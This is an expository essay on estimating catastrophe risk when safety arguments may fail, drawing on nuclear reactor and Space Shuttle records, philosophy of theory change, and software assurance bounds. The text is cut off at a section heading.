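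The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, was the first full-scale assessment of reactor accident risk. It took three years, cost about four million dollars, and estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). American reactors of the type it studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, too few to test the estimate. According to the study, nobody could prove that it had included every accident path, but it was unlikely to have missed an important one.

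In a later assessment of five American plants, the NRC noted that experience had revealed types of failure that analysts had not fully recognised in 1975, including hidden dependencies between systems and single causes that disable several components. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent one in ten chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

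### The accident record

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated from past accidents that a core melts about once in 3,700 reactor-years. Their longer account, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), lists four such accidents in commercial power reactors during 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011: Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima. They count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because all three had the same cause.

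At WASH-1400's rate, 14,766 reactor-years should have produced 14,766/20,000, or 0.74 meltdowns. If accidents are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly n is:

P(n) = λⁿe^−λ / n!

With λ at 0.74, the chance of four or more accidents is about 0.7%, so the four accidents are strong evidence that the world's reactors melted down more often than once in 20,000 reactor-years. The true rate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of one in 1,442 to one in 13,548 reactor-years.

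The result depends on which reactors belong in the comparison. WASH-1400 covered only two types of American water-cooled reactor. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were of these types, but Chernobyl's was a Soviet design that used graphite, and the Dumfries reactor was cooled by gas. Even if all 14,766 reactor-years had come from the two types, the chance of two or more meltdowns at WASH-1400's rate would be about 17%. For American reactors alone, with one meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years, the chance of at least one is also about 17%. Neither outcome is unlikely enough to refute the study.

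WASH-1400 also gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the accident probabilities in its charts. Five times its meltdown rate is one in 4,000, close to the observed worldwide rate. According to Rose and Sweeting, later studies of individual American and German plants gave rates from one in 250,000 to about one in 2,900. The highest of these was slightly above the observed average. These assessments predicted a rare event much more accurately than a claim that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

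It is also unclear what counts as a meltdown. Raju lists eight meltdowns in 15,247 reactor-years, or one every 1,906 reactor-years. He counts each Fukushima reactor separately and leaves out Dumfries, but includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The two lists have only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in common. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no complete record that could settle the matter.

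### Old reactors and new designs

Pooling accidents from different decades may make today's reactors look too dangerous. WASH-1400 warned against applying its rate to the reactors of the year 2000, because it expected later ones to be safer. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* makes the same argument, expecting the industry to learn from each accident and improve both new designs and existing plants.

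There are too few meltdowns to show whether this has happened, so Rose and Sweeting also examined smaller incidents. They estimate that the annual chance of an incident fell from 1% per reactor in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. But this trend comes from one of their two lists, and the other shows no clear improvement. Both lists include only incidents that became public. The United States has several times as many recorded incidents per reactor-year as other countries, and Rose and Sweeting cannot tell whether its reactors are less safe or its reporting is better.

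Raju cites manufacturers' claims of meltdown rates of one in 1.4 million reactor-years for a French design, one in two million for an American one and one in ten million for Russian reactors in India. He tested these claims against the accident record and found the last to be wrong with a confidence of 1 − 4 × 10^-24, even when he counted the Fukushima meltdowns as one. Allowing for gradual improvement over the decades weakened the result, but the probability that any of the claims was right remained below one in a billion.

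Raju's test is less decisive than it looks from these numbers. The safety claims are about new designs, while the accidents happened in older reactors for which nobody had claimed such safety. Raju also assumed that safety had improved by a factor of 50 at most since the first commercial reactors. This assumption almost rules out a reactor 1,000 times safer than the historical average before any data are considered. A probability such as 4 × 10^-24 also holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Raju warns against reading these figures as precise, and his tables contain minor errors, such as dating Three Mile Island to 1977 instead of 1979.

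The manufacturers' figures are still hard to believe, because no operating record could support them. If reactors run for T reactor-years without a meltdown, the meltdown rate could still be as high as 3/T at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a rate of one per million reactor-years would take three million reactor-years without a meltdown, or nearly 7,000 years with the world's 443 reactors. Indian officials called their safety record impeccable after fewer than 400 reactor-years, but a fleet averaging one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years has a 67% chance of running for 394 without one. The NRC's later assessment advised caution about any estimate below one per 100,000 reactor-years.

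### Two lost Space Shuttles

WASH-1400 took some of its methods from NASA, whose managers made a much bolder claim about the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at roughly one in 100.

The Shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost. Management's rate implies 0.00135 expected losses in 135 flights, and the engineers' rate implies 1.35. By the formula above, the probability of exactly two losses is about one in 1.1 million at management's rate and 24% at the engineers' rate, which is about 260,000 times as high. Someone who initially thought management was 1,000 times as likely as the engineers to be right should now think the engineers are about 260 times as likely as management to be right.

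This comparison is slightly unfair to management, because Feynman reported the estimates after Challenger, and the accident may have influenced the engineers' figures. One Shuttle was lost in the 110 flights that followed. That loss alone favours the engineers' estimate by a factor of about 330, so someone who had started at 1,000 to one for management would still favour management by about 3 to one. A single accident can discredit a very low estimate, but less so if the estimate deserved more trust beforehand.

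Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any risk from about one in 560 to one in 19 per flight, so they do not show that the engineers' figure was exactly right either.

### Estimates that held up

Some experts judge their own uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Doctors also estimated their patients' chances of survival fairly well, although they do not normally express those chances as numbers. Feedback is not always enough. Financial analysts overestimated company profit growth even though companies regularly report their profits.

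In Bailey's study, six national laboratories that measure physical standards such as mass and length had the best record. They share methods and regularly compare results. Large disagreements between them were rare, though still far more common than the bell curve predicts. The same laboratories did much worse at chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, so skill and care alone do not explain their success with physical standards. Laboratories can also agree closely while making the same mistake. Work on a new definition of the kilogram revealed inconsistencies between an older measurement method and a new one based on counting silicon atoms.

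Reactor analysts get useful feedback about pumps and valves because their failures are common enough to count, but they get very little about whether their list of accident paths is complete. According to an NRC history, fault trees help find unexpected weaknesses in a plant, but their meltdown probabilities are trustworthy only if analysts have enough data and can imagine the important ways a plant might fail.

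## How often accepted scientific theories are overturned

An analyst may build a good model, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still get the wrong answer because the underlying science omits a process that nobody has yet discovered. In Ord and colleagues' formula, P(T) is the probability that the background theory is adequate. Philosophers have long argued about how much the record of abandoned theories should lower this probability.

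### Kelvin's sound calculation

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a correct calculation can fail in this way. He assumed that the Earth began hot and has cooled ever since by conduction, the passage of heat through solid rock. Cooling starts at the surface and works inwards, so as time passes, the temperature near the surface rises less steeply with depth. The steepness today therefore reveals how long the cooling has lasted:

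t = θ² / (πκg²)

Here t is the age, θ is how much hotter the rock initially was than the surface, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and g is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. With round values of 1,500°C for θ, one-millionth of a square metre per second for κ, and 0.03°C per metre for g, the formula gives about 25 million years, within Kelvin's range of 20 to 40 million.

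The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than 100 times the top of that range. More cautious inputs would not have corrected the estimate. Doubling the starting temperature raises the age only to 100 million years, and reaching 4.5 billion would require a starting temperature of about 20,000°C, far hotter than the surface of the Sun.

Part of the error in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age came from his model, although Ord and colleagues treat the missing heat from radioactive decay as a failure of theory. The model left out the slow flow of hot rock deep in the Earth, which carries heat upwards and keeps the temperature rising steeply with depth near the surface for much longer than conduction alone would. Physicists of Kelvin's time already knew that heat can move this way.

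A false belief can also persist in a field where it is easy to check. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

### Laudan's argument from abandoned theories

People were already using such failures to attack science in general in the 1890s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy predicted in 1893 that later generations would regard some of his century's science much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. Philosophers now call this reasoning the pessimistic meta-induction. It holds that most accepted theories of the past were false, so present theories probably are too.

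The modern form of the argument from overturned theories is a reply to scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if they weren't. For example, quantum electrodynamics predicts the electron's magnetism to within one part in a billion, and it is hard to see how a badly mistaken theory could do that.

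Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed 12 theories that had once been successful but referred to things that do not exist, such as the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He counted a theory as successful if it explained many kinds of cases and led to confirmed predictions. He added that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find "half a dozen" successful theories whose terms do not.

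Philosophers read the argument in two ways, which have very different consequences for P(T). Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out both. The more modest version attacks only the realists' inference from success to truth:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable test of a theory's truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Most past theories differ from them in significant ways, so most past theories are false.
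4. Many of those false theories were successful.
5. Success is therefore not a reliable test of truth.

This conclusion is compatible with every present theory being true. The more ambitious version does estimate how many are false:

1. By today's standards, most successful theories, past and present, are false.
2. Today's successful theories have no relevant advantage over earlier ones.
3. Success is not a reliable sign of truth, and there is no other reliable sign.
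4. Any given successful theory of today is therefore probably false.

Laudan's ratio of six to one is an informal estimate. He introduced it with "I daresay" and gave no rule for deciding what counts as one theory or as a success. Taken literally, the ratio would give a present theory a one in seven chance of being true, or about 14%.

Later philosophers found more impressive cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a 20-entry list by Peter Vickers, which includes Niels Bohr's correct prediction of the light that ionised helium emits. Bohr derived the prediction from a model of the atom that physicists later replaced. Such cases strengthen the modest version because they show that false assumptions can lead to precise and surprising predictions. They don't establish a rate, since Vickers was looking for cases of this kind.

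### Counting theories or counting moments

Even an accurate count of past theories could mislead, as Marc Lange pointed out in 2002. Suppose that science has ten fields, each with one accepted theory at a time. Nine fields have always had the same true theory, while the tenth has gone through 91 false ones. Then 91 of the 100 theories ever accepted are false, even though nine of the ten accepted at any moment are true.

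Lange called the mistake of confusing these two figures the turnover fallacy. Saatsi illustrates it with a ten-seat company board whose membership has changed 240 times in ten years. All the changes could have been in one seat, so a new member shouldn't conclude from the total that most of the board will be gone within a year.

Saatsi replies that Laudan's argument does not commit the fallacy because it concerns whether theories are true, not when scientists will replace them. This defends Laudan's case against inferring truth from success, but it does not help estimate P(T). A risk analyst uses whichever theory a field accepts at the time, so the relevant figure in Lange's example is the share of accepted theories that are false at any given moment, which is 10%. An analyst who also knows which field a theory belongs to can estimate P(T) more accurately, with a high value in the nine stable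 fields and a very low one in the tenth.

### The missing base rate

Laudan's list also leaves out all the theories that failed from the start. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test for a rare disease. Most positive results can be wrong even if the test is fairly accurate, as with Ioannidis's significant findings.

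The same reasoning, which Magnus and Callender take partly from Peter Lewis, can explain Laudan's ratio even if success is a good test of truth. Suppose scientists in some past century proposed 1,000 theories, of which eight were true. If all the true theories and 5% of the false ones succeeded, there would be about 50 successful false theories and eight successful true ones, a ratio of roughly six to one. Now suppose half of 1,000 modern theories are true. With the same error rates, 500 true theories and 25 false ones would succeed, so a successful theory would have a 95% chance of being true.

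Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the present. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can count or fairly sample the theories that scientists have considered, and ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. They think this undermines both realists who argue from success to truth, since they have to assume that a fairly large share of present theories is true, and pessimists, who have to assume that this share has not risen over time.

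Saatsi doubts that the missing class of theories makes sense. Counting theories that were neither true nor successful requires deciding whether a theory counts if an eminent scientist proposed it or only if a journal published it, and the supposed accuracy of success as a test of truth depends on that decision.

Some realists reject the comparison with medical screening. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that a theory is not a random draw from a population, as the comparison assumes. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) adds that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This is fair, but the difficulty then becomes deciding which theories are well established.

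Magnus and Callender recommend judging each theory on its own evidence, and the history of atoms supports them. Around 1900 many physicists doubted that atoms existed, partly because so many earlier theories about invisible things had failed. Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in liquids then persuaded one leading sceptic after another. A physicist who kept relying on the record of past failures would have been wrong about atoms. The historical rate is best treated as a starting point for P(T) that strong evidence for a particular theory can outweigh.

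### Whether recent science is different

Almost all of Laudan's examples are old, and most scientific work is recent. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and claims that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable since then. His examples elsewhere include the atomic theory of matter, evolution and the role of viruses and bacteria in disease. If the number of theories grows in line with the amount of work, at most a fifth of theories date from before 1950. Even if six-sevenths of those failed, as Laudan's ratio implies, only about one in six of all theories would have failed, provided the later ones are stable.

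Brad Wray replied that scientists could have used the same argument in 1890 or 1950 and would have been wrong. The mathematics of steady growth supports him. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, the latest 60 years contain seven-eighths of all the work so far, whatever the date. In the 1960s, Derek de Solla Price found that the number of publications had already been growing exponentially for at least a century (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025, *The Scientization of Science*). So most science was also recent before relativity and quantum theory, yet those theories still overturned the physics of the time.

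The amount of work may also be a poor measure of how severely scientists have tested their theories. Physics World reports an analysis in which the number of papers grew exponentially but knowledge, by the researchers' own index, grew only linearly. If knowledge has grown linearly since 1700, less than a fifth of all knowledge up to 2010 dates from after 1950, compared with 80% of the work.

Recent theories have also had less time to be overturned. Newton's theory of gravity lasted more than 200 years before Einstein replaced it, so 60 years without being overturned would have been weak evidence that it was correct.

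Fahrbach's *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* has a better argument than the growth in papers. It claims that the best current theories have far more predictive success than any theory that scientists later rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Wray, whose argument implies that Einstein's theory of gravity is as likely to be rejected as the theory of crystal spheres was. Earlier scientists may have been just as confident in their theories, but they had weaker evidence. If this is right, the date of a theory matters much less than the range and precision of the tests it has passed.

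### What survives when a theory falls

Many realists concede that past theories were false but argue that the parts responsible for their success were true. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this view, called selective realism, in the 1990s. Augustin Fresnel, for example, worked out how much light a surface reflects while believing that light was a vibration in the ether. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism contains the same equations. Some selective realists, called structural realists, expect only such mathematical relations to last.

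Newton's theory of gravity is an even clearer case. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and in Newton's theory the pull of the other planets causes 531 arcseconds of this turning per century. Einstein's theory retains that result and explains another 43 arcseconds that Newton's could not. Einstein insisted on recovering Newton's law as an approximation because he knew how much it had explained.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) calls such defences Pyrrhic victories. In a later book, he objects that realists use today's science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise that the two coincide. Psillos answers that historians can find the sources of a theory's success without mentioning its successor, as Einstein did with Newton.

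Philosophers also disagree about which parts of a theory count as essential. Timothy Lyons argued that Psillos's test was too vague to apply. Vickers proposed in 2017 that a false assumption does not count against realism if a weaker claim that follows from it is enough to derive the same prediction. In the case of caloric, this would mean that a physicist needed only some of what follows from the belief that heat is a material substance, not the belief itself.

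Selective realism matters for risk estimates because a false theory can still be adequate for the calculation, as Newton's is for most calculations about asteroids. Counting false theories therefore overstates how many are inadequate, perhaps greatly.

But Kelvin's case shows how little this can help. The conduction equation central to his theory is still correct. His estimate failed because he applied it to a planet with another source of heat. Selective realists can usually say afterwards which assumptions a success did not depend on, but a risk analyst needs to know beforehand whether the answer depends on an untested one.

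### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

Kelvin could not have included radioactivity, however careful he was. Stanford built a separate argument on such cases in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006):

1. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as the accepted theory did, and that later scientists came to accept.
2. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious alternative.
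3. There are therefore probably serious alternatives to many of today's fundamental theories that nobody has thought of.

The argument concerns a method scientists often use, which is to eliminate every rival theory they can think of and accept what remains. That method is reliable only if the truth is among the theories they considered. Stanford thinks human minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" the possibilities, a phrase quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* The argument does not depend on counting false theories.

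A number of cases support the first premise well, but nobody has counted how often scientists did think of the right alternative. One objection to the second premise is that there are now far more scientists, who will think of more alternatives, though perhaps not many more if they have all had the same training.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a theory nobody has thought of yet is a threat only if it differs radically from the present one. If new theories mostly preserve what was successful in old ones, the next theory of gravity will probably agree with Einstein's wherever anyone has checked it. This makes familiar predictions more secure, but it is less reassuring about conditions that nobody has observed. For example, Newton's theory closely matches Einstein's for a falling apple, but only Einstein's predicts that clocks run slower near a massive star.

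Stanford's argument is therefore most relevant to safety reports that reason by elimination. A report may show that no known process could cause a disaster, just as Kelvin could have shown that no known heat source could keep the Earth hot for billions of years. But to conclude that no process at all could cause one, the report would need a complete list of possible processes. Stanford's argument is weaker when the evidence doesn't depend on such a list, such as astronomers' observations that stars have survived violent collisions for billions of years.

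### Samples of theories and treatments

Moti Mizrahi objected that the theories Laudan cited all dated from before the twentieth century and that Laudan had chosen them for their success. In 2013 Mizrahi instead collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. He classified 72% of the sample as accepted, 15% as abandoned and 12% as still debated.

Because the sample is small, six abandoned theories out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%. The sample may also contain too few failures, because authors are more likely to write about theories that are still in use. More seriously, "accepted" means accepted now, and a similar sample drawn in 1850 would have included the light-carrying ether among the accepted theories. Mizrahi's figures are good evidence against the claim that nearly all theories are eventually abandoned, but they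 cannot show how many of the accepted 72% are adequate.

Researchers can test accepted ideas more directly in medicine, by running trials of treatments that doctors already use. If a trial shows the treatment is no better than a previous or simpler one, the result is called a medical reversal. Prasad and colleagues (2013) and Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) collected such reversals from trials in leading medical journals.

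Researchers tend to test treatments they already doubt, so the failure rate among tested treatments is higher than the rate among all treatments. Suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments and 100 of them do not work. If researchers test 60 of the useless ones and 90 of the others, 40% of the tested treatments fail, four times the true rate of 10%. Leading journals may increase the difference by preferring surprising results.

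Reversals are also weaker evidence of errors in theories than of errors in applying them. A drug may lower blood pressure as physiologists expect without lengthening patients' lives. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this is usually a failure of the model, so it bears on P(M|T), not P(T).

### Which values of P(T) the record supports

Any value for P(T) depends on whether the theory is mature. Laudan complained that some realists call a science mature only when its new theories preserve the old ones, which makes it true by definition that mature theories survive. He also pointed out that physics, the most mature science, had produced the ether theory.

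There are better signs that a theory will last. Carnegie Mellon University's *Networks of Concepts Demonstrate How Scientific Knowledge Grows* describes research in which a field's core concepts became more stable as it developed, while most new ideas appeared at the edges. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers expects a claim to last if a large, international and diverse group of scientists agrees on it almost unanimously. Geology is a hard case for this test because, by Laudan's account, geologists between 1920 and 1960 had successful theories that denied that continents move sideways. A defender of Vickers would need to show that geologists agreed less widely than this suggests.

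The record supports a P(T) of about 99% for a mature theory applied where scientists have tested it thoroughly. Newton's mechanics and Fresnel's equations still work where Newton and Fresnel used them. A count of theories can hardly justify a higher figure. By the same rule as for reactors without a meltdown, even 300 independent mature theories with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such theories, probably more than exist. Anyone who assigns a P(T) of 99.9% must therefore rely on evidence for the particular theory, such as the very high precision of quantum electrodynamics.

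A mature theory is more likely to fail when an analyst applies it to new conditions, as Kelvin did with the deep interior of the Earth. No one has counted how often this happens. Mizrahi found that 15% of the theories in his sample had been abandoned, which is a cautious guide because the sample included theories that were less well tested. That would put P(T) between 85% and 99%.

In a young field, the chance that an accepted theory will not be overturned can be estimated only within a wide range, from about 15% to 70%. The lower end is Laudan's ratio, a guess based on selected cases. It suits young fields better than mature ones because many of his examples, such as phlogiston, come from the early years of their science. The upper end is the share of theories in Mizrahi's sample that are accepted, which should be too high for a young field because the sample also included mature theories.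 Where about half of published findings fail when repeated, as in several social sciences, the estimate for a theory built on those findings should be no higher than the middle of the range. Analysts in such fields often treat a working assumption as settled theory. Ord and colleagues give the example of the efficient market hypothesis, on which economists base a standard formula for pricing options.

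An argument cannot be more reliable than its theory, so these values are also upper limits on P(A). Suppose a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument against it fails. With a P(T) of 99%, the total risk is at least one in 100,000. With a P(T) of 50%, it is at least one in 2,000, or 50 times higher. This comparison assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely in both fields if the argument fails, but it could be more likely in either one.

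## How likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails

Records of past errors help to estimate how often arguments fail, but a risk estimate also depends on P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. This probability usually affects the estimate most because it is far less certain. The error records suggest that a serious argument's chance of failing is between about one in 1,000 and one in three, a 300-fold range. P(X|¬A) can be practically zero, as it is for a catastrophe involving pink unicorns, or close to 1, as it is for the collapse of a bridge whose designers forgot the weight of the traffic. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion and its argument has a 1% chance of failing. If P(X|¬A) is one in a million, the total risk is about 11 in a billion. If it is one in ten, the total risk is about one in 1,000.

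Error statistics cannot supply P(X|¬A), because they count faulty papers and do not track what happened after a safety argument failed. A flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger. Finding an error in the calculations for a bridge, for example, does not make the bridge weaker. Johnson recounts how physicists abandoned one collider safety argument after another, but adds that this does not make the LHC dangerous. Ord and colleagues call P(X|¬A) the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and think few people would claim to know its value for the LHC.

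### Returning to the earlier probability

A reader who learns that an argument is worthless can go back to the probability they held before they saw it. For example, if they thought an experiment had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster before they read its safety report, and the report's argument turns out to be worthless, they can go back to one in 10,000.

For an event without precedent, the probability assigned before considering the argument is often a guess. It may also rest on the same evidence as the failed argument. Someone who assumed colliders were safe because cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon cannot rely on that assumption if the cosmic-ray argument fails.

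Returning to the earlier probability can also be too optimistic, because reassuring reports about real dangers are nearly always flawed, while many about harmless things are sound. Suppose scientists propose a million experiments, of which 100 would cause a disaster. Experts write reassuring reports on all the harmless ones, and 10% of these reports, or 99,990, contain a serious flaw. The experts recognise half of the dangerous experiments but write flawed, reassuring reports on the other 50. About one in 2,000 flawed reports then concerns a real danger, which is five times the original probability of one in 10,000. If the experts had recognised 90% of the dangers, the two probabilities would be equal. Returning to the earlier probability is therefore right only if experts miss real dangers at the same rate as they write flawed reports about harmless things.

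### The record of similar hazards

Another approach is to look at how often similar ventures ended in disaster, counting only those whose safety arguments failed. If 100 of 10,000 past ventures had failed safety arguments, and one of those 100 ended in disaster, P(X|¬A) is one in 100. The overall accident rate, one in 10,000, would be far too low because it includes the 9,900 ventures whose arguments held.

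Historians can rarely count how often failed arguments led to catastrophe, because failures that did no harm may never come to light. Estimates based on known failures will therefore make P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, look too high. For catastrophes that would kill everyone, the estimates will be too low, because no one would survive to record them.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing the method behind a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters, if it also predicts those. A model of asteroid impacts, for example, also predicts how often small asteroids strike. This check is weaker when large disasters have different causes from small ones, as when a single tsunami disables a dozen generators that normally fail one at a time.

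### Flaws that could also cause the disaster

Most mistakes in a safety argument are unrelated to the danger, so it helps to ask which ones would make the catastrophe more likely. P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, is an average of the probabilities of catastrophe given each possible flaw, weighted by how common each flaw is. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

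| Flaw | Share of argument failures | Chance of catastrophe with this flaw | Contribution to P(X\|¬A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 60% | 1 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| Omitted process | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 30 in a million |
| Inadequate theory | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 in a million |

The total risk is about one in 1,000, and 97% of it comes from flaws in the theory, which are the rarest kind. A reviewer who wants to reduce the risk estimate should therefore examine the theory, even though arithmetic mistakes are six times as common.

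This method requires a complete list of flaws, which nobody can guarantee, and a probability for each, which may depend on unknown science. Johnson describes such a catch-22 at the LHC. One safety argument relied on Hawking radiation, which the LHC might be the first machine to test. To work out what would happen without Hawking radiation, physicists would also need to know whether space has hidden dimensions, which the LHC might also help to answer.

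### Assuming the worst

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a method that avoids estimating P(X|¬A) by setting it to 1. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert assessing a protection system, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The expert cannot fully describe their uncertainty about the system's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed), but is willing to say, with confidence 1 − x, that this probability is at most y.

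Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. In the most pessimistic one, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The expected probability of failure is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with x as the chance that the argument fails, y as the risk if it is sound, and disaster assumed to be certain if it fails. If the expert is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, then x is 0.05, y is 0.0001, and the bound is about 5%, almost all of which comes from the expert's doubt.

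Such a bound is very demanding. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000, an expert who believes the true value is below one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that belief. A claim of one in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

An expert who is sure that y is off by at most a factor of 100 can replace the 1 in the formula with 100 × y. In the 95% example, this lowers the bound from 5% to about 0.06%. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such limits are harder to defend, because the expert has to explain how they know how large the mistake could be.

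Real judgements can be much less pessimistic than the worst-case bound. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety system. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below one in 100, and their judgements implied an expected failure probability of about one in 100. The worst-case bound for the same confidence is about 11%. Their expected value was still at the very edge of the range they thought probably contained the true value, because a small chance of a high failure rate raises the average considerably.

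Successful tests also lower the bound quickly. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider the bound too pessimistic to be useful when it rests on the expert's initial beliefs alone. But a single success rules out the worst case, a system that always fails. For an expert who is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 2,000, the bound falls from 5.05% to 1.3% after one successful test, 0.23% after ten and 0.09% after 50. It never falls below one in 2,000, however many tests the system passes, unless the expert also allows some chance that the system is perfect.

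The British nuclear industry faced this problem in the early 1990s while licensing the Sizewell B reactor. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reactor's shutdown software needed a failure probability no worse than one in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the lower standard, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

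Setting P(X|¬A) to 1 is reasonable when the argument is the only reason to expect safety and nobody can test the system first. An encryption method under constant attack nearly fits this description, because a flaw in its security proof may be all an attacker needs. Using 1 as an upper bound is also useful when a decision would be acceptable even in the worst case. It is a poor estimate for the LHC, because most mistakes in the safety papers would leave the Earth unharmed. If one safety argument in 10,000 fails, a value of 1 would put the chance of the Earth's destruction at no less than one in 10,000, regardless of the physics.

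### Independent arguments and shared flaws

If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. Giddings and Mangano use the same principle in their layered argument about black holes.

Shared flaws can remove most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a common flaw that defeats both arguments. For each argument to fail 10% of the time overall, it must also have a 5.26% chance of failing when the common flaw is absent. The chance that both fail is then:

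0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

The second argument reduces the doubt from 10% to 5.3%, whereas an independent one would reduce it to 1%. A third argument with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.01%, and adding more such arguments could never bring it below 5%. If nobody knows how far two arguments overlap, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider independence unlikely in practice. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real operating conditions, they have reason to suspect they misunderstood the system in other ways too. That makes a proof that the software meets its specification less convincing, because the specification may be wrong too.

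In one example, two sets of tests are used to show that a system is safe enough. Each set relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and even if the assumption is true, the results leave a 10% chance that the system is not safe enough. One set alone justifies 81% confidence in the system. Adding the second raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both assumptions are false, but only to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If the assumptions are always true or false together, the second set adds no confidence. These figures rest on the cautious premise that two valid sets of tests are no more convincing than one.

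Combining different kinds of argument can help more. In another of their examples, a mathematical proof has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption but leaves no doubt if the assumption is true. Adding one set of tests raises the justified confidence from 90% to 98.1% if the tests and the proof are independent, but only to 94.5% if there is a 5% chance that both assumptions are false. Engineers can also design a second argument to avoid the known weaknesses of the first, so that the two fail together even less often than independent arguments would. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that engineers are usually sceptical of such claims about backup systems, and that a second argument with weaker assumptions will probably need more evidence.

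In a small field, it may be impossible to find a qualified independent reviewer. Johnson cites CERN's claim that half of the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and an anthropologist's description of particle physics as a close community.

Adding reasons strengthens a conclusion only if each reason can support it without the others. When a conclusion needs every one of its supporting claims, doubts accumulate as errors do in a long calculation. If 20 such claims are independent and each deserves 95% confidence, the conclusion deserves only 36%. A more cautious rule, which holds however the claims are correlated, subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. Here the 20 doubts of 5% total 100%, so the rule guarantees no confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules in earlier work, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025)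 they no longer recommend them for general use. Both rules treat every claim as indispensable, although some claims in a real safety case back one another up.

### When a second argument lowers confidence

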